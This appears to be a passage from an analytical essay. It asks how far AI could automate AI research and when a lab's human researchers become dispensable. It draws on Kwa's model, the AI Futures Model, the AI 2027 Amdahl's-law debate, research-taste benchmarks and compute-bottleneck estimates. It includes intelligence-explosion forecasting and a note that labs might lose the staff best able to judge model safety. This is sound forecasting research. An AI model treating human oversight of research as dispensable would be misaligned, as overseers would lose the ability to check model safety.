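With a 10% cut-off, the largest group of staff that counts as marginal is about 65% of the total when α is 0.10 and 26% when it is 0.35. These proportions are the same whether AI does half of the research or 99%, although a given percentage loss means far more lost research at the more automated lab because it works much faster. If everyone leaves, output is zero at any automated share below 100%, so a lab like this never reaches the replacement milestone for its whole staff, however large its speedup.

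If 90% of the staff left, the lab's overall pace would fall by less than its research output, because larger training runs also improve its models. At Kwa's starting values, software efficiency doubles about 2.3 times a year and compute 1.4 times. The departures would cut the total from 3.7 doublings a year to between 3.2 and 2.4, a loss of 13% to 35%. The gap between the two declines would shrink later, as software came to provide more of the progress.

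In this model, people are interchangeable and easy to reassign. When 900 of 1,000 researchers leave, the remaining 100 spread out across every task that AI can't do, and they do each one as well as the people who left. In a real lab, the loss could be larger or smaller than in the table, depending on who stays.

Nobody knows whether an exponent chosen for a growing lab would also hold for one that had just lost most of its people. Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. An α of 0.35 fits that description, but an α of 0.10 implies a loss of only about a fifth, which few people would call dramatic. Their remark is an intuition rather than an estimate, and it combines two different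 cases. Having fewer researchers also reduces duplicated work, which slowing them all down does not.

Kwa's equations also leave out the effort of supervising AI. In Liang's model, people have to specify what they want, check the result and correct errors. Liang finds that this effort either grows in proportion to the size of the job or stops growing as jobs get larger, with no gradual stage in between. If it grows in proportion, a lab that gets a hundred times as much work from its AI may need many more people to check it, and losing 90% of them would do more damage than in the table.

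### Evidence that the bottleneck is less strict

Kwa's first equation assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. In July, Kwa (2026) tested a version of this assumption with data from Anthropic, whose contributors were adding eight times as much code a day to its codebase as in 2021–2024.

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then cutting coding time to zero would let them at most double the other work. They would have a use for only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are only useful in fixed proportions. If the elasticity were 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase, and researchers would spend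 only 3.5% of their time on it. At 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast and take 17% of their time, which Kwa treats as about the limit of what is believable. Kwa concludes that the elasticity between coding and other research work is at least 0.5.

AI-written code can be wordy, which weakens the evidence a little. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. Dividing by a middle estimate of 1.83 still leaves a 4.4-fold increase, more than double the limit. A bigger worry is code that hardly anybody needs, such as Kwa's example from METR of redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. If three quarters of the new code were of this kind, useful code would only have doubled, and a strict bottleneck would fit the data.

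Even if Kwa is right, a lab would still need its staff at an elasticity of 0.5. At any elasticity of 1 or below, research output falls to zero when some necessary kind of work stops completely. Within that range, a higher elasticity helps only if the lab still has a few people to do that work.

### When AI can do every task

At the opposite extreme, AI can do everything the staff can do, and its labour adds to theirs. A lab with 1,000 researchers and AI equal to another 9,000 has the labour of 10,000, a tenfold uplift. If all the researchers leave, the lab loses 10% of its labour and, with diminishing returns to labour, less than 10% of its research output. In this case, a lab reaches the replacement milestone at an uplift of only 2, when AI first supplies as much labour as the people do.

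The AI Futures Model starts close to Kwa's world and ends in this one. Its coding tasks can substitute for one another only weakly, so coding stops without people as long as AI can't do some of them. But the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%, by default 105%. The ceiling is above 100% only so that the curve reaches 100% at a finite level of ability instead of approaching it forever. With a ceiling of 105%, the curve reaches 100% where an ordinary logistic curve of the same shape is at about 95%. In effect, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI can also do the last 5% of tasks by then.

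Human coders can become dispensable in the model only because of this ceiling. Once the curve crosses 100%, AI can do some work on every task, so coding can continue without the coders. AI also keeps getting faster at tasks it can already do, and eventually reaches the Automated Coder, the point at which AI alone produces as much as the coders could without AI. The coders still give the lab a large advantage at first, because they can concentrate on the tasks at which AI is slowest. The expected uplift at that point is therefore 20 or 32 rather than 2.

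Lifland and colleagues defend a ceiling above 100% because they expect AI to be able to do all important coding tasks eventually. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better than AI at some of them. Their assumption seems more plausible over the long run, since nobody has named a coding task that AI could never learn. But Kwa calls the choice of 105% "somewhat arbitrary". With a ceiling of 101%, AI would have to get as far as the 99% point on the ordinary curve to automate all coding. Data from labs where AI does half or even three quarters of the coding can't show which ceiling is right, because curves with ceilings of 100%, 101% and 105% are almost indistinguishable in that range.

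Research can speed up enormously while people remain essential to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a lab with fixed numbers of people and chips, in which AI never does all of the research. Progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip grow fast enough, which happens in 49% of the simulations. Even then, the lab would stop if everyone left, because some tasks would still need people. Economists disagree about how likely such acceleration is. According to a literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones stresses the "weak links" that hold back the rest of the economy, while Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cautiously favor the second view but note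 that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Newman's earlier critique, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), bases its main argument on Amdahl's law. For their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland had first estimated how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next. Their medians were 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a SAR, 19 more years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to artificial superintelligence, which would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They then shortened these times by applying progress speedups of 5, 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 times.

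Newman objected that speedups of this size are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. At 2,000 times the old pace, the lab does a 2,000-hour working year's work in one hour. If people still had to do one eight-hour day of that work at their old speed, the speedup could not exceed 250. Newman expected many such tasks to remain, because producing a model also involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others.

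AI 2027 already contained an answer to this kind of objection. It described an imaginary AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at 2. The example is sound because the law covers how quickly people get through a fixed set of tasks, not how useful those tasks are. Newman replied that overall progress isn't simply the product of two factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

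Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more effective reply in the comments on the essay. He proposed interpreting each milestone as a claim about AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, a superhuman coder has to beat the engineers at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest, and a SAR has to do the same for all of researchers' work. If AI is at least as good as people at every task and 30 times as fast, no task remains at human speed. Greenblatt did not write AI 2027, but Lifland endorsed this answer to the Amdahl objection. One of the scenario's authors added a small qualification that a SAR could be slightly worse than people at a few activities, provided it still did the whole job 30 times as fast.

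Newman accepted the point in a follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached a milestone, and applied the objection to the time before the milestone instead. If a SAR has to be good at everything that goes into a new model, including vague tasks whose results are hard to check, people may need longer to build one, and they have to do so without a SAR's help. Newman still found the highest speedups hard to believe, but conceded that this might be a failure of intuition.

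The exchange shifts the uncertainty about when staff become marginal from what follows a milestone to when it is reached. Under the April 2025 definitions, an AI with one serious weakness is not yet a SAR, however impressive the rest of its work. The newer Automated Coder has a looser definition, which requires AI only to match the human coders' total output. An AI may meet this definition while being far slower than people at some tasks, so Amdahl's law still matters after that milestone.

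### Three labs with a tenfold uplift

Nobody can work out from a lab's uplift what would happen if its staff left unless they also know whether AI has such a weakness. The formula f = 1 − 1/uplift makes this easy to miss. At an uplift of 10 it gives 90%, which in Kwa's model means AI does 90% of the tasks and none of the others, but under simple addition means AI supplies 90% of the labour and could do any task.

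Tadepalli's model includes both possibilities and everything between them. The calculation below uses its strictest form, in which tasks cannot substitute for one another. Three labs each have 1,000 researchers and AI labour equal to another 9,000, and differ only in the share of tasks that AI can do. The table shows how much labour, counted in researchers, each lab can use after some of its staff leave.

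| Researchers who stay | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 95% of tasks | AI can do every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 9,010 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

When AI can do 90% of tasks, all 1,000 people are busy with the other 10%, so the lab loses usable labour with every resignation. When AI can do 95%, about 474 people can cover the rest. The other 526 do work that AI could also do, so losing them would barely slow the lab, but any further departures would soon slow it noticeably. Of the three labs, only the one whose AI can do every task could lose its whole staff and stay within a 10% cut-off, and only that lab has passed the replacement milestone.

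If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the labs lose less usable labour when staff leave, though both still lose all of it if nobody remains. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses and 100 people remaining, the lab whose AI can do 90% of tasks keeps 64% of its usable labour instead of 10%, and the lab at 95% keeps 83% instead of 20%.

All three labs report the same uplift before anyone resigns. Recording how staff spend their time wouldn't distinguish the labs either, because the 526 people the second lab could spare are as busy as everyone else. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026) identifies the same gap in research on office work in general. Published estimates of the share of work that must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum human share the work requires. To find that minimum, a lab would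 have to let people stop doing tasks and see which ones AI failed to take over.

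## Whether AI can choose which research to do

AI may fail to take over the work of deciding what to test and interpreting the results. In the earlier example of training a model on easier mathematics problems first, an agent could set up both runs within minutes. But somebody had to suspect that the order of the problems mattered, choose this idea over twenty others that needed the same chips, and judge whether the gain was real. If only people can do this, a lab's research will still stop when its researchers leave, even if its coding agents are perfect.

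Choosing research well may become even more important as coding takes less effort. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a test from 1,099 real research proposals, warn that agents unable to judge an idea reliably beforehand could scale up flawed methods instead of useful science.

Not every forecast depends on research taste. Kwa's model for METR has no separate term for it, while in the AI Futures Model it is the main difference between the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

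### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project calls this stretch the second stage of its model, after the automation of coding. Its central equation is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimental work the lab completes with its coders and chips, and taste is how much the lab gains from each unit of that work. Doubling either doubles research effort, which improves the algorithms much as research output does in Kwa's equations.

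In the model, research taste is how much a researcher gets out of an experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand has 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal curve, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. Someone better than 84% of colleagues gets 1.5 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher, and someone better than 98% gets 2.3 times as much. The evidence for this curve is slight. A survey of 12 people roughly fits it, but the forecasters themselves recommend treating the survey with great caution.

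The project rates AI's taste on the same scale and assumes that it rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The project's median settings imply that taste doubles with each 16-fold increase in effective compute, so AI would need about 200 times as much to go from the median researcher's level to that of the best in a thousand. At the growth rates that Kwa assumed for January 2026, which come to about 13-fold a year, this would take two years. The forecasters estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills, which may be a poor guide to taste. They also had to guess the starting point. In Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, AI reaches the median researcher's taste at around the time it makes coding ten times as fast.

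Better research taste also speeds up the research that improves taste. Once AI does all the research, the pace depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With median settings and no help from extra chips or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the project's simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

Between the AC and the SAR, human researchers matter to the extent that their taste is better than AI's. Researchers with worse taste let AI choose for them, and the company's taste is the average across all researchers after this substitution. The company gains little at first because AI replaces only the choices of the researchers with the weakest taste. The gains grow as AI passes the median researcher. When AI matches the best researcher, it has reached the SAR's level of taste, and researchers'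 own choices no longer add anything.

The forecasters don't say what a lab would lose if its researchers left during this period, but their rules are enough to calculate the loss of taste:

| Share of staff with worse taste than AI | AI's taste | Company's taste with staff | Loss if all staff leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 0.65 | 1.11 | 41% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.23 | 18% |
| 84% | 1.53 | 1.59 | 4% |
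| 98% | 2.33 | 2.34 | Under 1% |
| 99.9% (SAR) | 3.70 | 3.70 | None |

With a 10% cut-off, the whole staff becomes marginal as a source of taste when AI has better taste than about two thirds of them. Going from median taste to that level takes only a little more than twice the effective compute, and reaching the SAR takes a further increase of about 85-fold. So if the model is right about taste, and AI can do the researchers' other work, a lab could do without its staff well before the SAR arrives.

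It seems odd that the best researchers would matter so little, and this result comes partly from two simplifications that make losing them look less harmful. The first is the averaging. Kwa objected that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than their share of the average, because they set directions for everyone else. One of the forecasters replied that the team had meant to replace the average with something better but had run out of time. The second is the assumption that a person and an AI together never choose better than the better of the two would alone. A researcher might catch a bad idea that AI would have pursued, even if AI's choices are better on average.

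### Who leaves

The averaging matters most when only some of the staff leave. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, whose taste varies as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. AI writes all the code. Each experiment's value equals the taste of whoever chose it. The 100 researchers with the best taste choose experiments worth 2.14 on average, and the other 900 choose experiments worth 0.98.

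The table shows how much the value of the lab's experiments changes under three assumptions. In the first column, each person has time to choose one experiment a week, and chips sit idle when nobody is free to choose an experiment for them. In the second, the remaining staff can choose all 1,000 experiments. In the third, each person again has time to choose only one, but AI with the research taste of a median researcher chooses whenever nobody with better taste is free.

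| Who leaves | One experiment per person | Those who stay choose everything | AI with median taste fills in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% at random | −90% | 0% | −17% |
| All but the best tenth | −80% | +95% | −9% |
| Only the best tenth | −20% | −11% | −9% |
| Everyone | −100% | −100% | −18% |

The second column follows the AI Futures Model, which averages taste over the researchers who remain. This strangely implies that a lab would nearly double the value of its research by losing 900 people. But the lab could have let its best 100 researchers choose all the research before anyone left, and surely would have if those 100 had had the time.

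In the third column, losing the best 100 people does as much damage as losing the other 900. Losing 90% of staff at random does nearly as much damage as losing everybody, because only about ten of the best 100 remain. The best researchers get the best outside offers, so a real walkout may not be random.

These columns all leave out Kwa's point about directions. Suppose the best tenth decide what the whole lab works on, and the value of every experiment depends on that decision. If they leave and AI with median taste takes over, the value of each experiment drops from 2.14 to 1, a loss of 53% instead of 9%. If the other 900 leave, the directions stay just as good. How much a lab would lose without its best people therefore depends more on whether their choices affect everyone's work than on how much better they are.

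### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Several tests published in 2026 measured parts of research taste. AI did well when researchers gave it a problem, but much worse when it had to pick which problems or proposals were worth pursuing.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of the first kind, has eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. The person or model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent did all the programming, so coding skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

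The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) to get as far as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models. An average run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute exponent of ½, 2.3 times the compute gives 1.5 times the research output, which is one standard deviation on the AI Futures Project's scale. If the experts were typical of a lab's researchers, the best of three experts would be nearly one standard deviation above the median, and Opus 5.5 nearly two. According to the first table, researchers would then add less than 1% to the lab's taste, at least for designing experiments on a problem somebody has already chosen.

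That estimate is rough, since it comes from eight tasks and the experts may not be typical. The trend is also hard to interpret. The compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if extra compute brings an expert only small gains late in a task, because the expert would then need much more compute to match a slightly better score.

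AI may also be good at choosing the next step in a project already under way. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic looked at real research sessions and found that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60%.

Choosing the problem seems harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from AI research, but the distinction between designing studies and choosing questions applies to both.

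Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and asked them to propose new work. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models often proposed the same broad directions as the researchers but did far worse on concrete approaches. A weakness of this scoring method is that a proposal better than anything people published would count as a miss.

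### Judging safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the choice between projects more directly in *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation). They asked whether AI could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to them, then wrote 135 new proposals answering such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other.

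Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, but only when it reasoned at length. At its lowest effort setting it scored 48%, no better than chance. No other model scored clearly above chance.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question.

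With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points either way, and the uncertainty is larger than that because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The difference between 60% and 50% may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either score and the human 77% is less likely to be.

The human figure is also limited, because it covers only pairs on which one researcher had a strong opinion. Before discussing the proposals and before the confident answers were selected, researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time. Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 23% because the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including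 discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with researchers and can't show who was right. If ten experienced people barely agree about most proposals, the average researcher's choice between them may be worth little, and a lab would lose little by letting AI choose instead. Or one or two of the ten may have excellent judgement that an agreement rate can't reveal, in which case the lab would need to know which researchers to keep.

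### What a score changes

AI can beat experts at designing experiments and still do badly on TASTE. One likely reason is that Sherburn's tasks came with a score to improve.

An agent assigned to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, can try a method, measure how often the model still flatters its users, and drop the method if the rate hasn't fallen. It doesn't need to know in advance which methods work. Suppose, for illustration, that only one method in 50 works. Someone who tries five has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that works, while an agent that tries 200 has a 98% chance. A model judging two written proposals can't use trial and error in this way. It has to predict which project would teach researchers more, often about future AI systems that nobody can test yet.

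Both approaches are useful in a lab, but the first works only if somebody has already picked a fault worth fixing and found a way to measure it. With a poor measure, agents would work on the wrong thing, however quickly they improved the score.

The distinction also appears in forecasts about AI in general. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer or a person can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. The taste tests fit this description. Opus 5.5 beat experts at experiments with a score, while even the best model at judging proposals agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with one another. But two noisy tests with different tasks are weak evidence that the gap is growing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives a more general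 answer of "no", based on early results from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI.

The gap may matter less for research pace than TASTE suggests. Safety research often lacks a good measure of success, but much of the work that makes models more capable has one. A lab can check whether a new method lowers training loss or improves results on a coding test, and it can try the method on a small model first. AI could therefore learn to choose this kind of research while it was still bad at choosing safety research. The lab might then keep its pace without its researchers, but it would lose the people best able to tell whether its models were safe.

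### Learning taste from experiments

Even if AI's taste is poor now, it might improve the way a young researcher's does. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research production into three factors: how many experiments someone runs, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose what to explore. Taste is the third factor, but people develop it largely through the first two, by running experiments and seeing which hunches hold up.

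A lab with cheap coding agents could have AI predict the results of 10,000 small experiments, run them all, and train the AI on its wrong predictions. That would give the AI experience of more experiments than any researcher will see in a career. The lab could add its own records of old experiments, including unpublished failures. Choosing experiments would then become a verifiable task, because every prediction would eventually be checked against a result.

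This reply to Kapoor and colleagues is strongest for choices that small experiments can settle. Some methods help small models but not large ones, so AI trained on small-model results could become confident about the wrong ideas. Research taste may also go out of date, because instincts formed on last year's models may fail on models built differently. The AI would then need new experience as much as the staff would. If AI learns less from each result than people do, it will need more experiments to keep up.

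Some choices never get a clear result. A lab that spends half a year on one approach doesn't find out what the other would have produced. If these are the only decisions AI can't make well, a lab could lose most of its researchers and keep nearly the same pace, as long as it kept the few who make these decisions. The number it would need depends largely on how many of its ideas it has the resources to test rather than argue about.

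## How limits on experiment compute change the answer

When chips for experiments are scarce, extra AI researchers speed up a lab only a little, because most of their experiments have to wait. Forecasters usually raise this as a reason to expect slower progress. But if extra labour adds little, losing people can also slow the lab less, so its human staff could become marginal even though AI has barely sped up its research.

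Forecasters can represent scarce chips with a low labour exponent α in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and AI that can do every research task adds its labour to theirs. The table shows how much AI labour the lab needs before losing all 1,000 researchers would reduce its output by 10%.

| Labour exponent α | AI labour needed, counted in researchers | Research speed at that point, compared with no AI |
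| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 540 | 1.04 times |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 1.4 times |
| 0.6 | 5,200 | 3 times |

If α is 0.1, staff become marginal once AI does about half as much work as they do, when research is only 4% faster than it would be without AI. The lab hasn't yet reached the replacement milestone, because its staff alone would still be faster than its AI alone. If α is 0.6, staff become marginal only once AI has tripled the speed of research. A forecaster who lowers α because compute is scarce should therefore expect less acceleration, but also expect staff to become marginal with weaker AI. That could happen earlier or later, because slower research also delays better AI.

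All this assumes that AI can do every task. In Kwa's model, AI can't do every task, and research stops when the last person leaves, no matter how small α is.

### When labour and compute need each other

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, losing half the labour always costs the same percentage of output, whether the lab had too many people for its chips or too few. That is doubtful if labour and compute are strong complements, meaning that neither can do much to make up for a lack of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more flexible formula:

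output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is close to 0, this formula behaves like the Cobb-Douglas formula with both exponents at ½. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and without more compute, output cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level, however much labour the lab adds. The table shows research output when a lab starts with labour and compute in balance and then changes only its labour.

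| Labour, compared with the start | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| One tenth | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Stronger complementarity makes extra labour less useful but a shortage of labour more harmful. A lab is safe from a mass departure only if it has more labour than its chips can use. Suppose AI that can do every task has already given the lab ten times its original labour. If all the people then leave, output falls by 5% in the Cobb-Douglas column and by 1% when ρ is −1. If the AI can't work without them, their departure stops research in both cases.

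So it matters whether frontier labs already have more labour than they can use. Their pay packages suggest that they don't, because a lab is unlikely to offer hundreds of millions of dollars to someone whose experiments would just wait for compute. But a lab might still pay that much for better experiments rather than more of them.

### A lab with 800 people and one week

Most people would find it easier to judge what a lab could do with a fraction of its staff than to estimate ρ. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use such judgments to estimate how much AI researchers would speed up a lab. Their three imaginary companies have the same total compute, 10 million H100 chips for a year, but very different amounts of labour and time.

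| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a frontier lab | Like a current lab's after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined lab with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so they get 50 years to think in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. By similar reasoning, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain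 why extra labour stops being useful at almost exactly the amount labs have now.

Greenblatt's guesses also imply how much research a lab would still get done if most of its staff left. SlowCorp has about 250 times less working time than NormalCorp and, by these guesses, makes a tenth of the progress, which corresponds to an α of about 0.4. With that exponent, NormalCorp would keep about half of its research output if it lost 3,200 of its 4,000 people but kept its year and its chips. The true figure could be higher, because SlowCorp is also held back by having no researchers above the median. Readers whose intuition is that the lab would keep more than half should also expect less from adding many AI researchers.

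Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why gains and losses might not mirror each other. Losing the best people could hurt more than adding others would help, because a few excellent researchers may be worth far more than the next few thousand. Labs may also have found a good balance between spending on salaries and chips, which any large change would upset. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests very little, but a hundred times the water doesn't multiply the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. If labour and compute were only useful in a narrow range of proportions, that growth should have left labs with far too few researchers to make good use of their chips.

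A commenter objected that the scarce input has always been experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than raw compute. The number of such experiments has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. Greenblatt replied that a lab with abundant AI labour could build smaller models and run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt estimated that this would mean training with about a thousandth of the compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this strategy plausible but doubted that experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models.

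One week is also too short for an ordinary large training run, and SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every employee, with no established way of using them. A lab that had always had few people would have automated far more of its experiments. These are reasonable criticisms of the argument about AutomatedCorp. A mass resignation, however, would leave a lab with working methods designed for a much larger staff, so SlowCorp may be a fair picture of that lab's first weeks but underestimate the pace it could reach after reorganising.

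### What researchers at the labs expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times its former labour. In this scenario the company gets enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate.

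| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would take instead | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years; 30 years | 2 years; 10 years | 1.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years; 10 years | Under 4 months; 3 or 4 years | 10; about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years; 10 years | 1 year; 1 or 2 years | 3; 5 to 10 |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Another pointed out that some methods fail in small models and work only in large ones, so a lab can't replace every big experiment with many small ones. The copies would help most with small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it.

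The five researchers disagreed about how much more a lab could learn from the chips it had. Estimates of the gain from avoiding bugs, which could include misguided questions as well as coding errors, ranged from 5% to fivefold. One researcher thought that allocating people and chips better could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while another said it "doesn't matter very much". All five came from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

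Nobody asked the researchers what would happen with less labour. Even if adding millions of AI researchers would barely help, a lab might not be able to spare its people. If 900 times the labour doubles research output, the Cobb-Douglas formula requires an α of 0.10, and losing 90% of today's labour would reduce output by 21%. The formula with ρ at −1 can also give a doubling, but the same loss would then reduce output by 82%. Both calculations treat the researchers' figures as research output, although the interviews were about overall progress, which includes gains from larger training runs.

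### Attempts to measure substitutability

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from labs' behaviour how well labour and compute substitute for each other. If wages rise relative to the price of chips, a lab that can easily substitute chips for staff will buy many more chips per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio will hardly change. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, or 27 company-years in total.

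The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 when compute is measured directly, which makes the two good substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is replaced by the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. The two results differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while each experiment at the size of the largest models became more expensive.

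For a lab that starts with labour and compute in balance, and gives them equal weight, the two estimates imply very different losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after losing 90% of labour |
| --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 46% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32% |
| 0 | 10% |

With an elasticity of 2.58, the formula also implies that a lab with no labour would keep about a third of its output. That makes no sense unless experiments can be designed without labour, so it is risky to apply an estimate from growing labs to a lab that has lost nearly all its staff.

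The data are weak as well. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every lab in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and don't claim to know which version is correct.

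Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive and propose better ways to measure the effect. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, though that would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. To learn about departures, a lab should also ask what would happen with half the researchers, because doubling and halving staff would have very different effects if researchers and compute are complements.

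If a lab divides its research budget well, an extra dollar spent on people should be as useful as an extra dollar spent on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that 1% more of an input then raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. An estimate they cite from 2024 puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, so losing 1% of researchers should reduce research effort by about a third of 1%. If that ratio held for larger losses, a lab could lose about 27% of its researchers before its effort fell by 10%. The ratio might not hold that far, since it is derived for small changes around a lab's normal budget.

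### When software progress feeds on itself

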